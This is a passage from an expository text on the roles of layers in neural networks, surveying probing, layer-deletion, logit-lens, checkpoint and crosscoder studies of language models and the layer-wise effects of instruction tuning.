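Neuroscientists also compare layers, but to find out which one best predicts human brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies from 2023 to 2025. In 22 of them, people in a scanner read, heard or watched something, and a model processed the same material. The researchers then fitted a linear map from a layer's activations to the scans and scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity.

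Intermediate layers usually scored best, but the position of the best layer varied a lot between models. LLaMA models peaked relatively early and OPT models about three-quarters of the way through. In the speech model Whisper's encoder, scores rose steadily with depth, while in video models they fell from the early layers onwards. Because the studies differ in their stimuli, brain regions and methods, López-Cardona and colleagues treat the effect of depth as a qualitative pattern.

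A brain score is in effect a linear probe with a scan as its label, so it needs similar baselines. When Lin and others compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Comparisons between layers are less affected by this problem, because all layers of a standard transformer have vectors of the same length. Antonello and Cheng found that the layers most like the brain were those whose activations varied along more dimensions. This seems to conflict with the idea that middle layers are useful because they compress, although their measure of dimension differs from matrix-based entropy.

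### What the best layer depends on

Which layer performs best depends partly on the test. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed this on one set of multiple-choice science questions. When they trained a linear classifier on each layer, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of depth and then declined. When they passed each layer's activations straight to the model's output step, accuracy stayed flat until roughly the middle and then rose towards the end. The second method favours late layers because the output step was trained on the last layer's activations. But it also reflects what the model needs to generate text, and next-token prediction likewise kept improving to full depth.

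Pooling, the method of combining many token vectors into one embedding, also matters. One common method averages over all tokens, while another prompts the model to summarize the text and keeps only the vector it would use to predict the next word. Using the second method, *ReverseEOL* (2026) found that the last layer was consistently worse than the best one in three 7-billion-parameter models, but the best was usually just before the last or very close to it, far from mid-depth. It tested sentence similarity, which also makes up nine of the 32 tasks in the test by Skean and colleagues, so the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain the difference. On text classification, *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications* (2025) also found that scores rose towards the upper layers, with a slight drop at the last.

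How a model's token vectors are pooled can matter more than which layer they come from. *M3DR* (2025) compared two versions of a document-search model based on Gemma 3, both using the final layer. The version that kept the last token's vector scored 49.3%, and the version that averaged the token vectors scored 35.9%. That gap is wider than most of the gaps between layers in the text tests, so a ranking of layers obtained with one pooling method may not hold for another.

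These tests consistently show only that the last layer of a model trained to predict the next token is seldom the best source of features for other tasks, not that the middle layers are generally best. Further training to produce embeddings can remove this disadvantage, much as alignment tuning did in Perception Encoder. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) compared layers of three models trained this way as sources of token vectors for a search task. In jina-embeddings-v4, the final layer beat every other by more than 2.5 points. In the smaller of two Qwen3 models, layer 20 of 28 scored highest, but only by 80.16 to 80.10.

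## Removing and swapping the layers of language models

A layer that supplies good features to a search engine may contribute little to the model's own output, so researchers test what each layer contributes by deleting layers from a trained language model or changing their order. These experiments have led to an account in which a language model works in four stages from input to output. An older account of this kind was based only on probes.

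### From grammar to meaning in BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing program. Such a program labels parts of speech, then works out the grammar of the sentence, and only then decides who did what to whom and which phrases refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues froze a 24-layer BERT and trained probes for eight tasks of this kind. The probe for layer $\ell$ could use that layer and all earlier ones, so its gain over the probe for layer $\ell-1$, written $\Delta^{(\ell)}$, measures what layer $\ell$ adds. The average depth of the gains is

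$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If layer 2 raised a score by six points and layer 10 raised it by two more, the average depth would be $(2 \times 6 + 10 \times 2)/8 = 4$.

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, the roles of participants, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The order was much the same in a 12-layer BERT.

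But this order holds only on average. For some tasks that depend on meaning, nearly every layer contributed. The depth also depended on the measure. Many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, but a probe with access to all the layers gave most weight to layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that easy cases can be resolved early from simple cues, while hard cases need more layers. The order could also reverse in individual sentences. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing "smoked".

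In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) used a probe called GridLoc, which took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layer depth. They found regularities stronger than the ones tied to depth, and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain BERT.

Fine-grained orderings across layers remain fragile in newer models. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens probed four instruction-tuned models for 16 categories of prompt. Some categories, such as spatial navigation, became readable at earlier layers than others in all four models, but the exact ranking depended on how Bouwens scaled the activations before probing. The ranking from the default scaling had a correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations, and 0.101 with the ranking from activation vectors scaled to the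 same length.

### One layer at a time

Interventions avoid some of these problems because they measure the effect on the model's own predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Lad, Lee and colleagues intervened on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The smallest has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 32 layers. They tested the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text.

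They used two interventions. Zero ablation deletes everything a layer would add. A swap runs two neighbouring layers in reverse order. If $h$ is the vector that enters the pair and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the layers' additions, the three cases are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal:}\quad & h + f_1(h) + f_2\big(h + f_1(h)\big)\\
\text{first layer of the pair deleted:}\quad & h + f_2(h)\\
\text{swapped:}\quad & h + f_2(h) + f_1\big(h + f_2(h)\big)
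\end{aligned}$$

If neither layer's addition depends on the other's, the swap changes nothing. A deletion still loses $f_1$.

Lad and colleagues scored the damage in two ways. One was the share of positions at which the altered model's most likely next token was still the original model's. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

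$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Checking whether the top token changes and measuring the divergence can each fail to show damage that the other shows. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The top token is the same, but the divergence is about 0.10. If the probabilities instead change from 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 to 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, the top token changes but the divergence is only 0.001.

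Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Middle layers were the most robust, and swapping them did less harm than deleting them. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

The first layer was an exception, as deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some Pythia models but largely preserved the predictions of GPT-2 models. The number of layers can't fully explain this difference, since the smallest GPT-2 has fewer layers than any of the Pythia models.

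The headline range measures agreement with the intact model, whether or not that model was right. It is an average over ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, so losses on difficult tokens could be larger. It also applies only to removing a single layer. If ten deletions each changed 5% of predictions independently, only about 60% would remain unchanged after all ten, and the loss could be greater if the deleted layers had been compensating for one another.

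### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues then compared the layers of the intact models using CKA and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar activations. Based on these blocks and the uneven damage, they proposed four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They studied the later stages in 16 models, adding members of the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

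Much of the evidence for where one stage gives way to the next comes from the logit lens, a method that a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally turns only its last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same output step to an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary, and norm is the usual rescaling. The distribution $p_\ell$ roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Its entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability.

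An invented example shows how the stages would affect one token. The text so far is "Magellan's crew were the first to circumnavigate", and the tokenizer has split the last word into "circum", "navig" and "ate". The model must predict the next word from the vector for "ate".

| Stage | Change to the vector for "ate" | Logit lens reading (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Attention brings in "circum" and "navig", so the vector represents the whole verb and not the past tense of "eat" | Spread over thousands of tokens |
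| Feature engineering | Layers add that the verb concerns a voyage and needs an object | Still spread out; best candidate at 3% |
| Prediction ensembling | Many neurons each make a few suitable tokens more likely | "the" 55%, "Earth" 15%, "Africa" 10% |
| Residual sharpening | Other neurons make weak candidates less likely | "the" 85%, "Earth" 8% |

Attention in the early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth, which is evidence for detokenization. Lad and colleagues also found early attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) that seem to join the pieces of words. In one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the last piece of a word such as "refurbishments" attends most strongly to the first piece. The head shows this pattern only on sequences that end in a multi-token word.

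The evidence for feature engineering comes from linear probes trained to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave high entropy, so the models had represented the word's meaning but had not yet settled on what came next. But a probe doesn't show that the model uses this information, and on this point the evidence is no stronger than the evidence from BERT.

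Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint, where the logit lens readings begin to approach the final prediction and "prediction neurons" appear. Lad and colleagues found these neurons by multiplying each MLP neuron's output weights by $W_U$, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a small set. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of depth. The two types are five to eight times as dense in some Phi models as in GPT-2, so the stage is much more pronounced in some model families than in others.

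"Ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to one prediction. Lad and colleagues selected 32 such neurons in GPT-2 XL and trained probes on them to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than those on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. However, the probes' task was easier, since they made only a yes-or-no prediction while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary.

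In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs' additions grow larger in all 16 models. Lad and colleagues tested the idea of residual sharpening by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its output, and repeating one 80% to 90% of the way through the model also improved benchmark scores.

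The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renamed this stage "residual calibration". The new name is slightly misleading, because a calibrated model is one whose confidence matches how often it is right, and lower entropy means only that the model is more confident. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) tracked confidence through the layers of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and two other models, and found that calibration is not confined to the final layers.

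If the four-stage account is right, the progression from general to task-specific features found in image classifiers only partly describes language models. Their first and last layers deal with tokens, which are specific to the model's input and output, and the more widely useful features are in the layers between.

### Why the first layer matters so much

Lad and colleagues infer from the damage caused by deleting the first layer that it is an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. But the later layers might fail regardless of what the first layer does. Deletion sets its output to zero, which is not a normal output for a layer, so the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. Replacing a layer's output with its average would disrupt the later layers less, but Lad and colleagues chose zero to keep the deletions comparable with the swaps.

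*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) examined six transformers that classify the rows of a table after reading some labelled rows as examples. As in language models, skipping an early layer usually did the most harm. The two models that tolerated it better, TabICL and LimiX-2M, both process the table heavily before it reaches the layers tested. LimiX-16M, a larger relative of LimiX-2M without that preprocessing, depended more on its first few layers. Balef and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly convert the input into a form that the later layers can use. If so, the first layer matters partly because it is next to the raw input.

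They also found that the original output module, which the logit lens uses, performed poorly when applied to an early layer of these models. When they trained a separate output module for each layer, the modules performed well from early layers on, so the early layers held the answer in a form that the original module couldn't decode. Belrose and others had already found the logit lens brittle in language models, and in 2023 they proposed a "tuned lens", which applies a learned correction to each layer before decoding it. A late rise in a logit lens curve may therefore reflect a change of format as well as progress towards a prediction.

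Balef and colleagues report stages in their models, but with different names and proportions. Prediction ensembling is clear in only two of the six models. The last layer matters less than in language models, and swapping layers does more harm. If the stages can be renamed and resized this freely, it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis.

### Redundancy and division of labour

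If a model can lose a middle layer and still predict the same token, the neighbouring layers may do the same work, which makes this robustness odd evidence for a theory of specialised stages. Lad and colleagues partly accept this. They found that when an MLP in the feature-engineering region is swapped with its neighbour, its output resembles that of the MLP it replaces more than its own usual output. This resemblance drops sharply about halfway through the network, and the MLPs beyond that point look more specialised. Layers within a stage may therefore be largely interchangeable even though the stages differ.

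Balef and colleagues tracked how skipping a layer in the tabular models affected performance at each later layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped at the next layer and then recovered over the following ones. The later layers made up for the loss, so they must have done some of the same work as the skipped layer. When the first layer was skipped, the later layers could not make up for the loss.

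They then trained a small model with a single layer that runs up to six times in succession. It did almost as well as a version with six layers that each had their own weights, and it used about a fifth of the parameters. A single layer that ran only once did clearly worse.

Looped language models, which pass a text through the same block of layers several times, allow a similar test with several layers in the loop. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared four of them with the three-stage account that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had developed from the four-stage one. In this account, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine the prediction. To follow the mixing, Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each token spreads its attention:

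$$\text{mixing score} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{H(A_i)}{\ln i}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, and $H(A_i)$ is the entropy of token $i$'s attention over itself and the tokens before it. The score is 0 if every token attends to a single position and 1 if every token spreads its attention evenly.

The stages mostly repeated within each loop instead of extending once across all the loops, so a layer's role in these models depends on its place in the loop rather than on total depth. Ouro, a model trained with loops from the start, showed roughly the mixing pattern of an ordinary Llama model in every loop. In later loops, its first layers moved the vectors away from a form that the logit lens could decode into a prediction, and its last layers moved them back.

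The exception was Huginn, whose mixing pattern matched no known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's rescaling of the vectors at every layer, which suppresses the oversized activations that cause the compression stage. None of the looped models compressed consistently, yet their middle layers still gave the best embeddings, which weakens the case that compression makes middle layers useful.

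The stages can also drift, as Ouro's did when it ran for more loops than in training. To isolate the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed in how much of the previous loop's state they carried forward. The stages stayed constant for up to 128 loops with a factor of 0.25, but with a factor of 1 they drifted and the model's predictions got worse.

### Attention and MLPs separately

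Deleting a whole layer can't separate the effects of its attention module from those of its MLP. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, switched off one or the other in Pythia-410M from a chosen layer to the end. The model's original first choice for the next token fell several orders of magnitude in rank when they switched off the MLPs from a fairly early layer on, and much less when they switched off attention from the same layer on.

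In a separate test, Nishikawa and colleagues switched off attention from a given layer onward at every position except the last. Starting at a later layer generally changed the predictions less, and the curves differed between two tokens of the same sentence. They interpret this as an early phase in which attention combines information across the text, followed by a phase in which MLPs refine the result. The design is biased towards that conclusion, because starting at layer 0 removes 24 attention updates and starting at layer 20 removes only four. The comparison between attention and MLPs is fairer, since it removes the same number of updates from each, but it comes from one small model and two prompts, and they judged the curves by eye.

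Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their four stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. Given this and the difference between the two tokens, feature engineering may not end at the same layer for every token in a sentence.

### What "this layer does X" can mean

The claim that layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B joins the pieces of words rests on the attention pattern of one head. To show that the model relies on that head, an experimenter would have to remove it and find that predictions get worse mainly after words made of several pieces. Even then, the result would cover only one head in one model, and other heads might do the same job. Saying that words are joined in layer 2 is a stronger claim, because it implies that little joining happens in other layers. Lad and colleagues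 describe their head as one of many mechanisms, concentrated in the first half of the network.

Claims about regions of a network have better support. Across many language models, deleting a middle layer does less damage than deleting the first, and neurons that directly promote particular tokens appear mostly in the second half. These findings are averages over tokens in finished models. They don't show that a layer holds nothing useful if deleting it does little damage, or that training it would have little effect. Finding where instruction tuning changes a network requires comparing the model before and after tuning.

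## The order in which layers and features settle

Researchers study when layers acquire their roles by using checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during training. Deleting layers from a finished model doesn't show this timing. Checkpoint studies broadly support the claim that early layers settle first, but they give much less support to the claim that general features form first. In language models, many of the first features to form respond to particular words, and the more abstract ones come later.

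### Comparing a layer with its final state

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and used SVCCA to compare each layer at every checkpoint with its own final version. A layer has settled when this similarity score stays close to 1. In both networks, the layers nearest the input settled first and the rest broadly followed in order of depth. The very top layers were an exception and settled earlier than their depth would suggest, probably because training pushes the output directly towards the correct labels, so these layers must resemble their final state as soon as the network classifies most pictures correctly.

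The bottom-up order follows partly from how a network is built. In a plain stack, a layer's activations usually keep changing as long as the activations of the layer below do, even if its own weights have stopped changing. The first layer has no layer below it, and it may also have little to learn. In the large network for retinal photographs, for example, the first layer stayed close to its random starting weights.

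SVCCA's plain average of correlations counts every direction in a layer equally. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many directions kept changing after a network's accuracy had levelled off, while those that had settled early stayed stable. They treat the drifting directions as noise that the task doesn't need, so their score weights each direction by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Suppose four of a layer's ten directions have a correlation of 1 with their final state and carry 90% of the activity, and the other six have a correlation of 0.2. The plain average is 0.52, but the weighted score is 0.92.

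The weighted score also showed the bottom-up order in LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time. For a deeper LSTM, the plain average gave noticeably different results.

### Freezing layers on a schedule

If the lower layers finish learning early, stopping their training early should do no harm. Raghu and colleagues tried this with a method they call freeze training, in which layer $k$ of $n$ stops learning after a fraction $k/n$ of the run. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would stop after 10% of training and the fifth after 50%. This saves computation, and on CIFAR-10 it also seemed to improve accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs. They compare it to early stopping, a standard way to prevent overfitting, but with a different stopping point for each layer.

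So the lower layers of these networks did not need the later part of training. Testing whether they had to learn before the upper layers would require a different schedule, one that froze the upper layers first.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments that froze one layer for the first 1,000 training steps in small transformers learning eight tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. In a two-layer model, freezing the output layer delayed the learning of addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. If the input layer had to learn first, one would expect the opposite. But with a different random seed, both freezes delayed addition, and a six-layer model showed no consistent difference, so these runs don't establish any order.

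Engineers have since developed freezing into a way to reduce the computation needed for training. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes systems that use each layer's progress to decide when to freeze it. The usual reason given for freezing the lowest layers first is that, in image networks, they have few parameters and quickly learn edges and textures. This order also saves computation, because training computes its updates backwards from the output and can stop at the lowest layer that is still learning. The popularity of bottom-up freezing is therefore not separate evidence about the order in which layers learn.

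### Checkpoints of language models

Skean and colleagues measured the layers of Pythia-410M at checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. The middle layers changed the most. Their entropy fell steadily, and their token vectors followed a smoother path from one token to the next. They connect the stability of the early layers with detokenization, since a layer that only assembles tokens into words could settle early in training.

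These summary measures, unlike SVCCA, don't compare a layer with its final state, so a layer could replace most of its features and keep the same entropy. If the entropy dip mostly reflects one oversized token, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found, some of the change in the middle layers may also be the growth of that token.

An early layer can, however, go on changing for a long time, at least in how easily a probe can read one property from it. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, probed the 24 layers of the multilingual model BLOOM-560M for the language of the input. At step 1,000, the probes did well at every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy in the first layer had dropped to 57%, and this layer had changed more than any other.

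Riemenschneider and Frank also looked for neurons whose activity predicts whether a sentence contains a given concept, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts in each language, they picked the 500 most predictive neurons in the whole model. Before training, the first layer held the largest share of these neurons, because an untrained network can identify a concept only from the words themselves. Its share was even larger at step 1,000. By step 100,000 the distribution had changed completely, with two new peaks beyond layer 10, and it barely changed after that. The most predictive neurons for a concept also became more alike across languages, mainly in layers 10 to 17.

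To test what these neurons do, Riemenschneider and Frank took the ones they had found with Spanish sentences, set them to their typical values for a concept, and let the model generate text. At training step 10,000, it wrote mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English. By then, the neurons represented the concept more independently of the language.

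### Following one feature through pretraining

Layer scores can't show which features a layer gains or loses. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a long list of rarely active features, can find individual features. But training separate autoencoders on two checkpoints produces two lists that don't obviously correspond. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B.

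For an input $x$, the crosscoder takes in the activations of the same layer at every checkpoint and computes one strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature. It then reconstructs the activations at checkpoint $\theta$ as

$$\hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}$$

The strength $f_i(x)$ is the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own vector $d_i^{\theta}$ for the feature and its own constant $b^{\theta}$. Training penalises long vectors, so $d_i^{\theta}$ shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help the reconstruction. The length of the vector therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and its direction shows how the model encodes the feature. A feature for plural nouns might have a length of 0.02 at step 512, 0.4 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 14,000.

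Ge and colleagues found some features that were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. The loss had fallen steeply before then, because the models were learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

Most features lasted once they had formed, and were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, date from that step or later. Their directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features shifted to directions nearly perpendicular to their old ones, and afterwards they rotated slowly. A probe trained on an early checkpoint may therefore fail on a later one even though the feature is still there.

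The order in which features appeared in Pythia-6.9B partly reflects which ones depend on others. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They respond when a token reappears and help predict what followed it the first time. For example, if "Emmett Till" appeared earlier in the text, they make "Till" more likely after a second "Emmett". This requires a record of which token came before which. Features sensitive to the broader context, such as whether a text is a review, also mostly arose late.

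Outside these groups, the link between complexity and timing is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated at 0.309 with the step at which each feature peaked. Complexity therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in timing (r² ≈ 0.10).

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's predictions. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", removing a few tens of features from Pythia-160M disrupted its choice between singular and plural verbs. Features for plural nouns formed earlier in training than features marking the end of the phrase between noun and verb. All these results come from one middle layer per model, so they show the order in which features formed but not the depth at which each first formed.

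### From particular words to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) used crosscoders to follow how three models with about a billion parameters each learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero at each checkpoint would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. Dividing a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all three gives shares that add up to 1, apart from rounding. The table shows some of the features they found in Pythia-1B, with checkpoints labelled by the number of training tokens.

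| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular words and word pieces mostly lost importance, while detectors for whole grammatical classes gained it. This shift continued after accuracy on the agreement tests had stopped improving, so a flat score doesn't mean that the features behind it have settled. Accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and several of the grammatical features became important only after that.

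In the multilingual BLOOM-1B, a feature for main verbs that appeared early in training worked only in English, and later checkpoints had more features that worked across several languages. Sharing grew most between languages written in the Latin alphabet. Many of the features Hindi shared with the other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

These results count against "general features first" if "general" means responding to many kinds of input. Simplicity and generality are easy to confuse because an edge filter in an image network is both simple and useful for many tasks, but a detector for "-ans" in a language model is simple and narrow. Neither crosscoder study tested whether the early features transfer to another task, so they could still be general in that stricter sense. Bayazit and colleagues also found features from very early checkpoints harder to interpret, so word detectors,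 which are the easiest kind to recognise, may look more typical of early training than they are.

### A grammar simple enough to calculate

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses an artificial grammar to study why a model would begin with local word patterns and use its full depth only later. In this grammar, a hidden symbol expands into two or three others, each of these expands again, and after three rounds the result is a sentence. Each level has eight possible symbols. A small transformer has to predict the last token from all the earlier ones. The test sentences use only three-way expansions.

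Parley can calculate the loss at which learning should first level off. Let $v$ be the number of symbols and $f$ the fraction of possible combinations that the grammar allows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} \approx \ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

The last three tokens might come from one three-way rule, or the last two might come from a two-way rule and be unrelated to the token before them. Each possibility leaves about $vf$ candidates for the final token, or two when $v = 8$ and $f = 1/4$. A model that can't determine which rule applies has a loss of about $0.69 + 0.52 = 1.21$, equivalent to choosing between 3.4 equally likely tokens. Once it can recognise the preceding group of three, it can determine which rule applies, and its loss falls to 0.69, equivalent to two candidates. The transformer's loss levelled off near 1.21 before falling further.

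Parley then trained linear probes on each layer to predict the last token. At the first plateau, probes predicted the token as well after a few layers as at the output, so the later layers added nothing that a linear probe could use. By the end of training, models with 6 and 12 layers had an encoder-decoder structure. The most abstract hidden symbol became readable around the middle layers, and the second half of the network gradually refined the prediction.

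The result depends on ambiguity about how a sentence divides into groups. When every training sentence had the same structure, no encoder-decoder structure formed, and a three-layer model used one layer for each level of the grammar. The calculation assumes randomly drawn rules arranged in strict levels, and the model predicts only the final token of each sentence. Parley derives values for the loss, but the evidence for the pattern across layers comes from the probes, so there is not yet a theory of why training produces it. The probes also don't show whether the first layers stop changing once the later ones come into use.

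### Fading features and still layers

A feature found in an early layer can also appear near the output. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on single layers of Pythia-12B and applied them to the other layers. Features from the first layers faded in the middle layers and partly returned at the last. They suggest that both ends of the network process details of particular tokens. However, their autoencoders keep only the strongest feature for each input, so a feature that seems to vanish may still be present but weaker than another.

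Their results on timing are harder to interpret because they used the same method, an autoencoder trained on the finished model. Fewer than 3% of its concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were by the end. But Ge and colleagues found that features change direction during training, so some of the concepts that seemed absent early on may have been present in directions the autoencoder couldn't detect.

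A layer that has stopped changing may also still have something useful to learn. In the deep networks studied in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), the deeper layers took steps 200 to 3,800 times smaller than those of the first layer. Freezing the deeper layers mid-training stopped the loss from falling, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall again, although the first layer kept learning features in both cases. A single trainable deeper layer was enough to end the plateau if it came directly after the first layer, but not if it was next to the output.

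## What instruction tuning changes at each depth

Supervised tuning changes a language model's weights at every depth, not only in the late layers. The activations change most near the output, but some changes in behaviour come from the early or middle layers. Where later training changes a model is easiest to test when its developers have published it both before and after post-training. The two versions have the same layers in the same order, so researchers can compare them layer by layer.

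### Base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral

Post-training often combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) isolated supervised fine-tuning in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, because these models come in a version with no other post-training. At every layer, they averaged the token vectors of each test input and compared the averages from the base and tuned models.

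In the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 64 layers, CKA between the two versions stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift (the distance between the two versions' average activations) stays below 1 for most of the network and rises to over 12 in the final five layers.

A CKA score of 0.94 is still high. In the example of the four cat and dog pictures, a layer that encodes species and colour scores 0.71 against a layer that encodes only species. If the second layer instead keeps both features but makes the colour neuron's values 45% larger, the score is 0.94. A drop of this size can therefore occur without the layer losing a feature. But the layer may still have lost one, because CKA gives little weight to directions with little variation.

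The mean shift looks far larger partly because CKA centres the activations, which removes any shift that is the same for every input. Adding 12 to one neuron's activation for all four pictures produces a mean shift of 12 but leaves CKA at 1. The mean shift is also not normalised by the size of the activations, which grow much larger near the output in both the base and tuned models. The same proportional change therefore produces a larger mean shift there than in the middle layers.

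For the weights, Zhao and colleagues ran their own fine-tuning on a separate dataset and measured the total change in the four attention matrices of each layer:

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \lVert W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2}$$

In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Zhao and colleagues' measure of change from instruction tuning rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to just over 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output. Their measure leaves out the MLPs and doesn't describe the weights of the published tuned models.

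*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares published models from before and after post-training. Only two small arrays of the 339 that hold Qwen2.5-7B's weights are identical in both versions, and none of the 291 in Llama 3.1 8B are. Yet the old and new weights of each layer have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in all eight pairs of models. That still allows a fair amount of change, since a change 14% as large as the original weights, at right angles to them, gives a similarity of 0.99. The average change was below 5% in six of the eight pairs, but 11% to 16% in the Llama 3.2 models.

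Zhao and colleagues also tried to locate the layers responsible for the tuned behaviour. When they decoded the next token from each layer of the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers and then rose above 0.60 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. They interpreted the rise as the point where task adaptation emerges. But predictions decoded this way improve late in language models generally, so the rise is weak evidence about tuning in particular.

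In their other test, they replaced a block of layers in one version with the same block from the other. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001 and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003, or three answers per 1,000 questions. These differences are too small to show which layers matter most, but they suggest that the two versions' layers are almost interchangeable on such questions. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that new knowledge is stored in the middle layers without displacing the old, and they propose a method that trains only those layers.

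### The largest edits and the most useful ones

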